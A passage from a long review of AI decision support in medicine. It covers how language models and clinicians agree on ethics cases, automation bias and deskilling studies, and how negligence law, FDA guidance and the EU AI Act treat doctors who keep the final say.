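A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck would produce. Researchers usually call 0.55 moderate.

Llama accounts for much of the disagreement. The models split on 27 cases, and in 13 of these Llama was the only one to differ from the other four. Those four therefore all agreed in 45 of the 59 cases that all five models answered. (Claude refused to answer the sixtieth.) Without Llama, the average agreement would have been between 86% and 88%.

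The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable their answers were. Gemini typically put its confidence at 0.95, yet it changed its answer between runs in six of the 60 cases. DeepSeek changed its answer in nine. The models also sometimes gave different reasons for the same answer. The researchers examined seven cases in which all five models said no and found materially different justifications in two.

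These results come from a task very different from advising on a real patient. The typical case was 18 words long, too short to include what the family has said or what the doctors have already tried. The models had to answer yes or no when a good ethicist might have asked a question or suggested a trial period. No trained ethicist helped write or label the cases, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the audit.

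### Physicians and models at the Mayo Clinic

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, compared the yes-or-no answers that five physicians at the Mayo Clinic and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5) gave to 44 invented cases about patient autonomy. In one case, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attacks has chest pain and refuses any help from the ambulance crew. He is distressed but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

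The physicians mostly agreed with one another (kappa 0.77), and the models agreed among themselves almost as well (0.73). But the models often disagreed with the physicians. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority in 27 of the 44 cases (kappa 0.32), Llama in 26 (0.14) and Gemini in 22 (0). Both groups would have seemed reliable if agreement had been measured only within each group.

At least some of the models' answers were plainly wrong. Gemini's answer was that a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old girl's broken elbow, although it wasn't an emergency and only her teacher was with her. When the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had the necessary consent, Gemini correctly answered that her parents or guardian would have to agree. This was hardly an ethical dilemma, and the original question hadn't explicitly raised the legal issue of consent.

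Rewording and otherwise changing the prompts raised the models' agreement with the physicians to between 38 and 40 of the 44 cases. But the researchers kept adjusting the prompts on those same cases until they could get no closer to the physicians' answers. This shows that someone who already knows the desired answers can steer a model towards them, not that the model would match physicians on a new case.

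Physicians don't always agree this well. The 25 physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study reached a kappa of only 0.24. The difference probably has more to do with the cases than with the physicians. Mugu and colleagues took some of their cases from published teaching cases in ethics and law, where a rule on consent or confidentiality often settles the matter. Chandak and colleagues wanted plausible cases with a real conflict between values, and their reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidates. Kappa depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose, so it makes little sense to compare the models' 0.55 in one study with the physicians' 0.24 in another.

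### How far ethicists agree with one another

Training in ethics doesn't remove the disagreement. Fox, Daskal and Stocking's *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (2007) followed up a survey from the early 1990s. In the original survey, people at a meeting of American ethics consultants were given descriptions of seven patients who were awake but showed no awareness, and were asked whether to continue life-prolonging treatment. They generally agreed on only one case, in which the patient's advance directive and the family's wishes were both to stop treatment, and 93% recommended stopping all of it. Their recommendations for the other six varied considerably, and what they would have wanted for themselves influenced their advice.

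A larger and more recent survey, *Bioethicists Today* (2024), covered the views of 824 American bioethicists on issues such as abortion and assisted dying. The respondents' broader moral commitments predicted their answers. They were more likely than the public to accept abortion and less likely to accept paying organ donors. Schonfeld (2024), in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, instead emphasises how much the respondents agreed. Both descriptions can be true, but agreement within a profession that is much less diverse than the population may partly reflect who joins it.

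Ethicists also rely on different authorities. In *On what grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter found very little overlap in the references that clinical ethics consultants used, even on the same topic. Kusterbeck, reporting on the study for a trade publication, writes that different references sometimes made the same point, but others reflected real disagreement, for example about treatment that doctors consider inappropriate.

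Committees that approve medical research vary too, although they do a different job. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* analysed the minutes of committees that had reviewed the same proposals, and found the widest differences over a contentious study of Chinese herbal medicine. Some people in that field would only require committees to apply written rules consistently, and would accept differences in ethical judgment. The same standard would suit a machine adviser. It should correctly identify whose consent the surgeon needs, but nobody can mark it wrong for favouring one side of a dilemma that divides ethicists.

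None of this compares ethicists with current models on the same cases. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the individual patient. For now, this finding is hard to interpret because 324 of the 357 cases about justice described a committee's decision, and a committee may well be right to care more about equal shares than a patient's own doctor does. The researchers plan to give the same cases to clinical ethicists and rare-disease specialists, which may provide the missing comparison.

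### Why agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Agreement among advisers can be evidence of truth if they reach their answers independently. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of three advisers has a 70% chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If all three always give the same answer, consulting all of them is no better than consulting one.

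Language models are closer to the second case. Their developers train them on much of the same text and often use similar methods to shape their answers, so two models may agree because they learned the same mistake. Training on human verdicts doesn't remove this problem, since a program like METHAD that learns from committees can at best reproduce their judgment. If a dilemma has no single right answer, the 70% figure has no meaning, and agreement among the models would show only that they give the values similar weight.

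Some of the newest tests are vulnerable to the same problem. *MedConstBench* (2026) examines how a written "constitution", a statement of principles for the model to follow, changes the answers of ten openly available models to clinical dilemmas. The same ten models also serve as judges, so they could miss a fault they all share. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* instead asked people to rate how useful they found GPT-4's advice on dilemmas from a newspaper column, compared with the advice of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings are informative, but people can find advice useful because it tells them what they hoped to hear.

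### When many clinicians ask similar models

Suppose that 60% of doctors would recommend dialysis to a woman like the mother and 40% would recommend care at home. If she asks two doctors at random, she has a 48% chance of hearing both recommendations. If both doctors pass on the same model's usual answer, she hears only one recommendation.

Losing that variety isn't always bad. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. A patient who has an operation mainly because of where she lives doesn't benefit from doctors elsewhere thinking differently. A shared model could reduce such differences, but it would do harm if it gave the same advice to patients who want different things.

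Models do respond to what patients want. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden details of their cases, such as a patient's wishes, three models changed their recommendations 23% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the cases unchanged. As with Basu's ratings, nobody knows how large the change should have been.

A clinic could consult several models to restore some variety, but this would often add little if the models resemble the four that all agreed in 45 of 59 cases in the audit. A majority vote would also hide the minority view again. Chandak and colleagues report more encouraging results, since the priorities of their 12 models varied about as much as those of the physicians, but they warn that choosing which models to include and how to count their votes is itself a value judgment.

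Seeing how doctors divide on cases like hers might help the mother more. If she learned that they split 60 to 40, she would at least know that choosing the less popular option wasn't foolish. She would also need to know why they split. Doctors who disagree about how long she will live may need better data, but doctors who disagree only about what her time is worth can't settle the question for her.

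## Whether people who keep the final say still deliberate

If a value conflict has no answer to look up, somebody has to choose, and three of the four positions leave that choice to a person. Software may forecast, advise or estimate what the patient would have wanted, but the woman, her daughter or her doctor has the final say. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before anyone uses it (BMJ, 2026).

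Having the final say doesn't guarantee deliberation. A doctor who reads "dialysis recommended", clicks "accept" and calls in the next patient has used his formal power, but he may not have weighed anything. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments that bear on how often this happens, though most concern decisions with a known right answer.

### Why agreeing is easier than disagreeing

The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, argues that a recommendation changes how a doctor judges a case, beyond adding one more piece of information. It frames the case, ranks some possibilities above others, and tends to come with the hospital's approval and validation statistics. Without a program, the doctor in the dialysis case might start by asking the woman what she enjoys about her days at home. If he sees "dialysis recommended" on the screen, he may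 instead start by looking for a reason not to recommend it. He will rarely find a decisive one when a patient wants both a longer life and her days at home.

De Melo-Martín adds that disagreeing with a recommendation may require a justification when agreeing doesn't. Suppose a hospital makes doctors type a reason whenever they reject the program's advice. One doctor leans slightly towards dialysis and another leans slightly towards care at home. The first clicks once, while the second has to write a paragraph defending a view he holds only weakly, and on a busy day he may decide it isn't worth it. Over hundreds of patients, the hospital would start more dialysis without anyone having judged that the extra months were worth more. (Fear of blame pushes the same way, since rejecting the advice looks worse if the patient then does badly.)

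Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital. Several preferred a system that they could overrule only by giving a reason, to prevent unsafe decisions. This requirement is sensible for warnings about dangerous drug combinations, which are usually worth a second look. In a value conflict, however, it makes rejecting the system's recommendation more work than accepting it, even though both choices are defensible.

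Time pressure should make all this worse. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe "decision substitution", in which a company sells a program as support but hurried clinicians let it decide. They argue that this happens whenever nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor checking whether dialysis is right for the woman needs the same long conversation he would have needed without the program.

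Time pressure doesn't always have such a simple effect, though. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, but time pressure weakened this effect. A program can therefore mislead people by agreeing with them. The daughter, who already favours dialysis, might become more certain after a program recommends it, and she would feel that she had checked her judgment.

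### When the advice is wrong

Researchers usually test for automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

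Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course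 may still have helped somewhat.

Inaccurate advice also lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions, from 62% to 50%, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of 259 clinicians. Withholding the program's least certain advice recovered only part of the loss.

These experiments show that advice influences doctors, but not that doctors stop thinking. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so it was reasonable to give the next one some weight. Anyone who gives weight to a usually reliable adviser will sometimes follow its mistakes. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system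 or to a human expert. An ethics consultant's opinion could presumably have a similar effect on the doctor in the dialysis case, though he could ask the consultant to defend it.

A program's omissions may matter as much as its recommendations. Sánchez reports a small study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read the scans unaided, but 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many such errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a doctor might similarly overlook the woman's Sundays with her daughter if the screen compared only her survival and hospital days under each treatment.

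### When the advice helps

The evidence that AI improves medical decisions is at least as strong, and most of the largest trials support it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which software marked possible polyps during the examination. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening and another trial that tested whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases.

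| Task | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in screening | 105,934 women | 5.0 per 1,000 | 6.4 per 1,000 | Sánchez |
| Finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | More than 36,000 patients | 36.7% | 44.7% | Zhou |
| Diagnosing complex written cases | 50 physicians | 74% (median score) | 76% (median score) | Sánchez |

The Swedish programme also cut the work of reading scans by 44%, with no increase in cancers appearing between screening rounds. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help in lung pathology. Accuracy rose, and pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong suggestion in only 0.2% of observations. That figure depends partly on how often the program was wrong, since a program that rarely errs gives pathologists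 few chances to be misled. The trial therefore doesn't show that they would catch most of its errors.

The small gain in the diagnosis trial could easily be due to chance. Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but *AI Consilium* (2026) lists a trial from the same year in which AI improved diagnosis, whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. In a further trial, GPT-4 helped physicians choose better next steps for patients, but they took longer, which suggests that they were doing more than copying answers.

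In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored 92% by itself and physicians scored 76%, so they would have done much better by copying it. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) takes such results as evidence against the common assumption that a person and a computer do better together than either does alone. The results also complicate the fear that doctors simply obey machines. Doctors sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice, probably because they often can't tell which is which. That is an argument for giving the human less say on factual questions. It doesn't apply when the doctor and the program disagree about what a month at home is worth, because neither has a measured accuracy on that question.

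Doctors may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of specialists with and without this help, including in their diagnoses and treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that the specialists weren't adopting the chatbot's content directly. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the specialists might have agreed with the chatbot anyway or barely read what it wrote.

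### Physicians who adapted the advice

The best view so far of how doctors reason with imperfect advice comes from an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical-care physicians chose how much fluid to give in difficult cases and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans. Five experts had rated every plan beforehand and judged at least three per patient somewhat likely to help. Having several plausible plans makes the task more like a value conflict than reading a mammogram is, although the experts were still judging medical benefit.

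The program compared each patient with similar past patients and favoured the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see its single recommended plan, two or three plans to consider, or one to three plans to avoid. Each physician saw one case without advice.

| What the physicians saw | How often they chose a top-rated plan | How often they would have by always following the advice |
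|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended plan | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Plans to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Plans to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw one recommended plan did significantly better than those who saw plans to avoid, and far better than they would have by always following the program's recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice of drugs, and these plans were much more often among the best. When the recommendation was good, they moved to a neighbouring plan less often than physicians without advice.

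Some physicians said that the advice had made them reconsider the patient, which looks like deliberation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", so feeling the need to justify a decision can prompt thought as well as discourage dissent. However, only seven of the 158 people who left comments mentioned thinking harder.

The same data contain signs of deference. Physicians chose the exact plan that the program recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase wasn't significantly smaller when the recommended plan was poor. Physicians who were shown a list of plans to avoid also tended to avoid good plans that the program had wrongly listed.

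Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less directive advice to leave more room for the physicians' own reasoning, but several physicians found the conflicting options confusing, and many wanted to know what to do rather than what to avoid. This suggests that a list of options doesn't always respect the doctor's or patient's judgment more than a recommendation does. But the sepsis physicians all wanted the patient to survive. A list may be more useful to the woman in the dialysis case, who has yet to decide what she wants most.

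### Whether unused skills decline

A doctor who keeps the final say needs to be able to reach a judgment without the program. The most widely reported evidence that this ability can fade comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. According to Zhou's summary, the study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused".

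The study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods, and it didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later group also included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. That difference can't explain the fall, but other differences between the patients might. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the software, but showed no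 clear gain or loss after it was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore come from a habit of waiting for the software's prompt, which wears off once doctors stop using it. That would be better than a lasting loss of skill, but hospitals usually buy software intending to keep using it, so the habit would have little chance to wear off.

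Starting out with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, suggest that doctors practise less of what the software does well and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their Polish study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

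All of these studies measured how well doctors spot something on a screen. Weighing a patient's wishes is a different skill, and a doctor who always began from a program's recommendation might get less practice at it. That worry is reasonable, but a six-point fall in adenoma detection is weak evidence of how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

### What override rates can show

Hospitals can count how often clinicians reject a system's output. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians ignored 49% to 96% of the medication alerts that interrupted their work. People can dismiss alerts as automatically as they accept them, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that clinicians think for themselves.

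Sánchez describes an independent check that found about 88% of the alerts from a sepsis model widely used in US hospitals were false. Two doctors could each receive 100 such alerts, 12 of them real, and have the same override rate of 88%. One might examine every patient and act on the 12 real alerts. The other might dismiss 88 at random and act on the rest, catching only one or two of the real cases.

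Low override rates are just as ambiguous. If doctors almost never reject a program's recommendations, the program may be excellent or the doctors may not be reading them. For factual questions, researchers can find out which by checking what happened to the patients. In a value conflict, they would need to know what the doctors would have chosen without the program. Suppose 40% of doctors would recommend care at home to a woman like the one in the dialysis case. If a program recommends dialysis and only 5% of similar doctors reject it, the program has probably changed many minds, but researchers couldn't tell that from the override rate alone.

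### What clinicians say about their own control

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training for general practice in Germany, all of whom used AI to some extent. Fourteen said that the clinical decision stayed with the physician. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Nine described using AI to check a view they had already formed. This is better than starting from the AI's answer, but it risks the false confirmation that misled the pathologists.

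The same doctors were less confident about the longer term. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them or nearly done so, and 11 feared that it could weaken independent or critical thinking. Several thought that accepting an answer was more tempting in general practice because there is often no colleague nearby to ask. One trainee observed that a doctor must already know enough to notice that an answer is wrong. When values conflict, noticing a wrong answer probably depends on knowing the patient.

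The physicians in Ghent also wanted final responsibility, but Van Cauwenberge and colleagues concluded that feeling in control mattered more to them than being in control. Many worried that AI would make doctors lazy, and others that it would create "tunnel vision" by reinforcing what a doctor already believed. They argued mainly about which jobs belong to doctors, and hardly ever explicitly mentioned patients' autonomy or any other ethical principle. Most had little experience with such systems, and the interviews used hypothetical ones, so their views may change as they use them.

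Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, re-examined interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians cared less about how a system worked than about what to do with its output. They largely relied on institutions to establish whether a system deserved trust and who was accountable for it, but reported little support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. It is reasonable for doctors to rely on the hospital to check a model's accuracy, since one doctor can't test it on thousands of patients. But the hospital can't certify in advance that a program's ranking fits a particular patient, and a doctor may assume that it has.

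Interviews can show what clinicians worry about, but not how much a program influences them. Saadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with misleading output. The clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

### From factual errors to value conflicts

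Most of the experiments with clinicians measure mistakes about facts, such as a missed cancer or a wrong diagnosis. Applying their results to value conflicts is an inference that could overstate or understate the influence of a program's advice. Advice might have less influence on value conflicts because people often feel strongly about such choices and don't regard a program as an authority on them, or more because no later scan or blood test will contradict it.

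Some experiments with the public suggest that advice affects value judgments. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice for or against it, and their answers tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have given the same answer without it. In Sim and colleagues' study of resuscitation choices, nine of the 75 decisions changed after participants read a program's reasons. These participants were deciding about their own care, but neither study tested relatives speaking for a patient or doctors advising one.

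A direct test could borrow part of its design from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). In that study, 35 trauma clinicians worked through 12 written emergencies, some with no AI, some with information from a simulated AI and some with information plus a recommendation. To study value conflicts, researchers could write cases like the dialysis case, in which everyone accepts the forecast, and ask doctors what they would recommend. They would randomly vary what the patient says matters most to her, and whether the program shows the forecast alone, with a recommendation for dialysis or with a recommendation for care at home. Because both options are defensible, the researchers could reverse the recommendation without having to decide which version is wrong.

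The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| What the program shows | Doctors recommending dialysis if she puts a longer life first | Doctors recommending dialysis if she puts time at home first |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 80% | 20% |
| Forecast, and recommends dialysis | 90% | 60% |
| Forecast, and recommends care at home | 40% | 10% |

Here, reversing the program's recommendation changes the share of doctors who recommend dialysis by 50 points, whatever the patient wants. The patient's priority changes that share by 60 points when doctors see only the forecast, but by 30 when they also see a recommendation. These doctors still have the final say, but the recommendation has halved the patient's influence on them. If her priority had still made a 60-point difference, the program would have shifted the doctors' advice without making them less responsive to her,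 which is a smaller problem.

Even a large shift wouldn't prove that doctors had stopped deliberating, because some might have read a good reason and changed their minds. The researchers should therefore also vary the program's reasons. If an irrelevant reason, such as the dialysis centre's recent renovation, persuades as many doctors as a relevant one, they probably aren't weighing reasons. Afterwards, the researchers could change a detail of the case, perhaps by offering the woman a smaller machine to use at home, and ask the doctors whether their recommendation still stands and why. Doctors who had only adopted the program's answer would struggle to respond, as the daughter did when a nurse told her about such a machine.

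The study would need roughly 390 independent answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%, and several answers from one doctor don't count as independent. Researchers should test some doctors under time pressure and ask all of the doctors how much they think the program influenced them. They should also include relatives of seriously ill patients, since a frightened, tired relative may respond to a recommendation quite differently from a doctor who has seen many.

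## Who answers for the decision and what the law requires

Suppose the doctor accepts a program's recommendation of dialysis after a few seconds' thought, and the woman spends an unhappy year at the centre before she dies. Her daughter then asks who is responsible. That question could mean at least four things.

The doctor helped cause what happened, because dialysis wouldn't have started without his order. The developers who ranked treatments by survival and the hospital that bought the program also helped cause it. Whether the doctor deserves blame depends on what he knew and could reasonably have found out. Legal liability is about who pays, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when a hospital pays for an employee's mistake. The daughter may also want someone to explain the decision, which matters most to defenders of the accountability claim.

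Even if the doctor couldn't check the program, he still helped cause the outcome, and the family can still sue him. He may escape blame if the hospital had tested the program and he had no reason to doubt it. If he relied on the program's survival forecast, he can explain that the hospital had validated it, as he would with a blood test. If he relied on its recommendation, the same answer explains why he trusted the program but not why dialysis was better for this woman.

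### When a program is right more often than doctors

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) asks whether a doctor in England is negligent for rejecting a diagnostic program that outperforms the average doctor. English courts compare a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent one. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must be logically defensible, so doctors can't protect an outdated practice just by agreeing with one another.

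Berz argues that a better average doesn't by itself oblige anyone to use a program or follow it. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat this one, and it may do worse for patients like this one. The patient must also show that the program would probably have spared her the harm. Take the earlier invented figures, in which doctors make six harmful errors per thousand decisions and a program makes four. If the program's four errors are among the same six, there is only a one-in-three chance that it would have got a harmed patient's case right. If its errors all fall on other patients, it would certainly have got hers right. The overall error rates are the same either way, so they can't prove her claim. (Running the program on her old records might.)

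For Berz, a doctor can come under a duty to follow a recommendation only if three conditions hold:

- Regulators have approved the program, and it suits the patient.
- A body such as NICE, which writes guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can see, in clinical terms, why it recommended what it did.

Even then, departing from the recommendation isn't automatically negligent, but the doctor needs a reasoned explanation, not just a vague unease about the software. For example, the patient might differ from those the program was built for, or might have refused the recommended treatment.

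Following a program can be negligent too. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had endorsed the tool, relying on it would look reasonable at first. It would look much less reasonable if the tool's instructions included a warning about such cases or if other findings suggested a tumour. When the stakes are this high, the doctor may be obliged to look further simply because they cannot see the reason for the program's output.

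He should also record how he used the output. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records the same way, so that whoever uses a black box may not be allowed to rely on its opacity as a defence.

This is a sensible standard for diagnosis, but it gives patients little protection when the choice depends on values. Some responsible doctors would recommend dialysis to the 82-year-old and others would recommend care at home, so *Bolam* would probably protect her doctor whichever he recommended, however little he had thought about it. The law on consent protects her better. Since the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery* in 2015, doctors have had to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A doctor who never mentioned care at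 home because the program had listed it under "other" could breach that duty, even though dialysis was a proper treatment.

### Protecting a justified departure

In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing argue from the purpose of medicine rather than case law. They hold that a doctor's freedom to decide deserves protection only because it helps patients. On their view, doctors have no right to ignore a program that demonstrably leads to decisions that better serve the patient's well-being and wishes. But doctors may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation if they have arguments that it isn't the best one for this patient.

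To do that, the doctor needs enough information about the program, the skill to combine its output with what the patient wants, and a workplace that lets them reject the program's recommendations. Funer and Wiesing know of nobody who wants to require doctors to follow AI, but they worry that without solid legal safeguards, fear of being sued will turn recommendations into "quasi-commands".

Berz agrees with Funer and Wiesing that a doctor should have a reason for departing from a recommendation. But Berz would let courts presume negligence when a doctor departs from guidance of the kind NICE issues, unless the doctor can justify it. Doctors already have to justify disagreeing more than agreeing, and this presumption adds to the imbalance, so a cautious doctor will conclude that agreeing is safer. Berz reduces the imbalance somewhat by asking doctors to document why they accepted an output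 as well as why they set one aside.

Courts could probably satisfy both sides by accepting any recorded, patient-specific reason a responsible doctor might hold, even if the patient later did badly. When the conflict is about values, a reason such as "she would rather be at home" should be enough.

Berz also considers how to settle a disagreement between a doctor and a program. A second doctor could review the case, or the hospital could require human review whenever the stakes are high or the program's confidence is low. Hospitals might also set up standing panels of people from medicine, data science, law and ethics. Berz is more wary of asking patients to settle the disagreement, because they "cannot reasonably be asked to arbitrate between rival epistemic authorities".

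That is right if the disagreement is about whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, but not if the doctor's recommendation and the program's differ only over which outcome is better for the patient.

### The FDA's test

American regulation of decision support applies to the software, not to the doctor who uses it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs for clinicians aren't regulated as medical devices. One test is whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't binding, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

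To meet this test, the FDA suggests that developers describe in plain language what information the program uses, how its method works, which patients supplied the data and how well it performed in studies. The program should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician wouldn't have time to review this information. Covington notes, however, that the FDA hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

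One of the FDA's examples, which is close to the dialysis case, is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines. Such programs may also rank the options. Until this year, a program that gave only one recommendation couldn't qualify. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate.

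Two options are appropriate for the 82-year-old, so a program that displayed only "dialysis" would presumably still count as a device. A program that listed dialysis first and care at home second could avoid regulation, even though the order depends on a value judgment. The guidance mentions that the scheme for prioritising options can help a clinician understand a recommendation, so a developer could disclose the weights when describing that scheme.

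The test is whether a clinician *could* review the basis of a recommendation, and it doesn't require anyone to do so. A program that fails is still allowed, but it has to follow the rules for devices. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients or relatives, such as the daughter, counts as a device whether or not it passes the test, though the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against all such software.

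### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a separate article requires the organisation using the system to ensure that this person has competence, training, authority and support.

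*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law places most of the duty concerning automation bias on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause it. It also argues that the duty would probably be hard to enforce. The first objection has some support from the trial in which wrong suggestions misled even doctors trained to use AI critically.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the start for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that this is a year later than planned and that medical devices remain high-risk. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, have until 2 December 2027. Missing technical standards were one reason for the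 delay. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date.

Some programs may be exempt from Article 14 for much longer. The rules will apply to a program already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a program in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying. The European Commission may also limit particular requirements where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

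Once Article 14 applies, it will give the overseer the means to deliberate but won't require her to. The same article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article requires no similar check before irreversible treatment.

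### Article 22 of the GDPR

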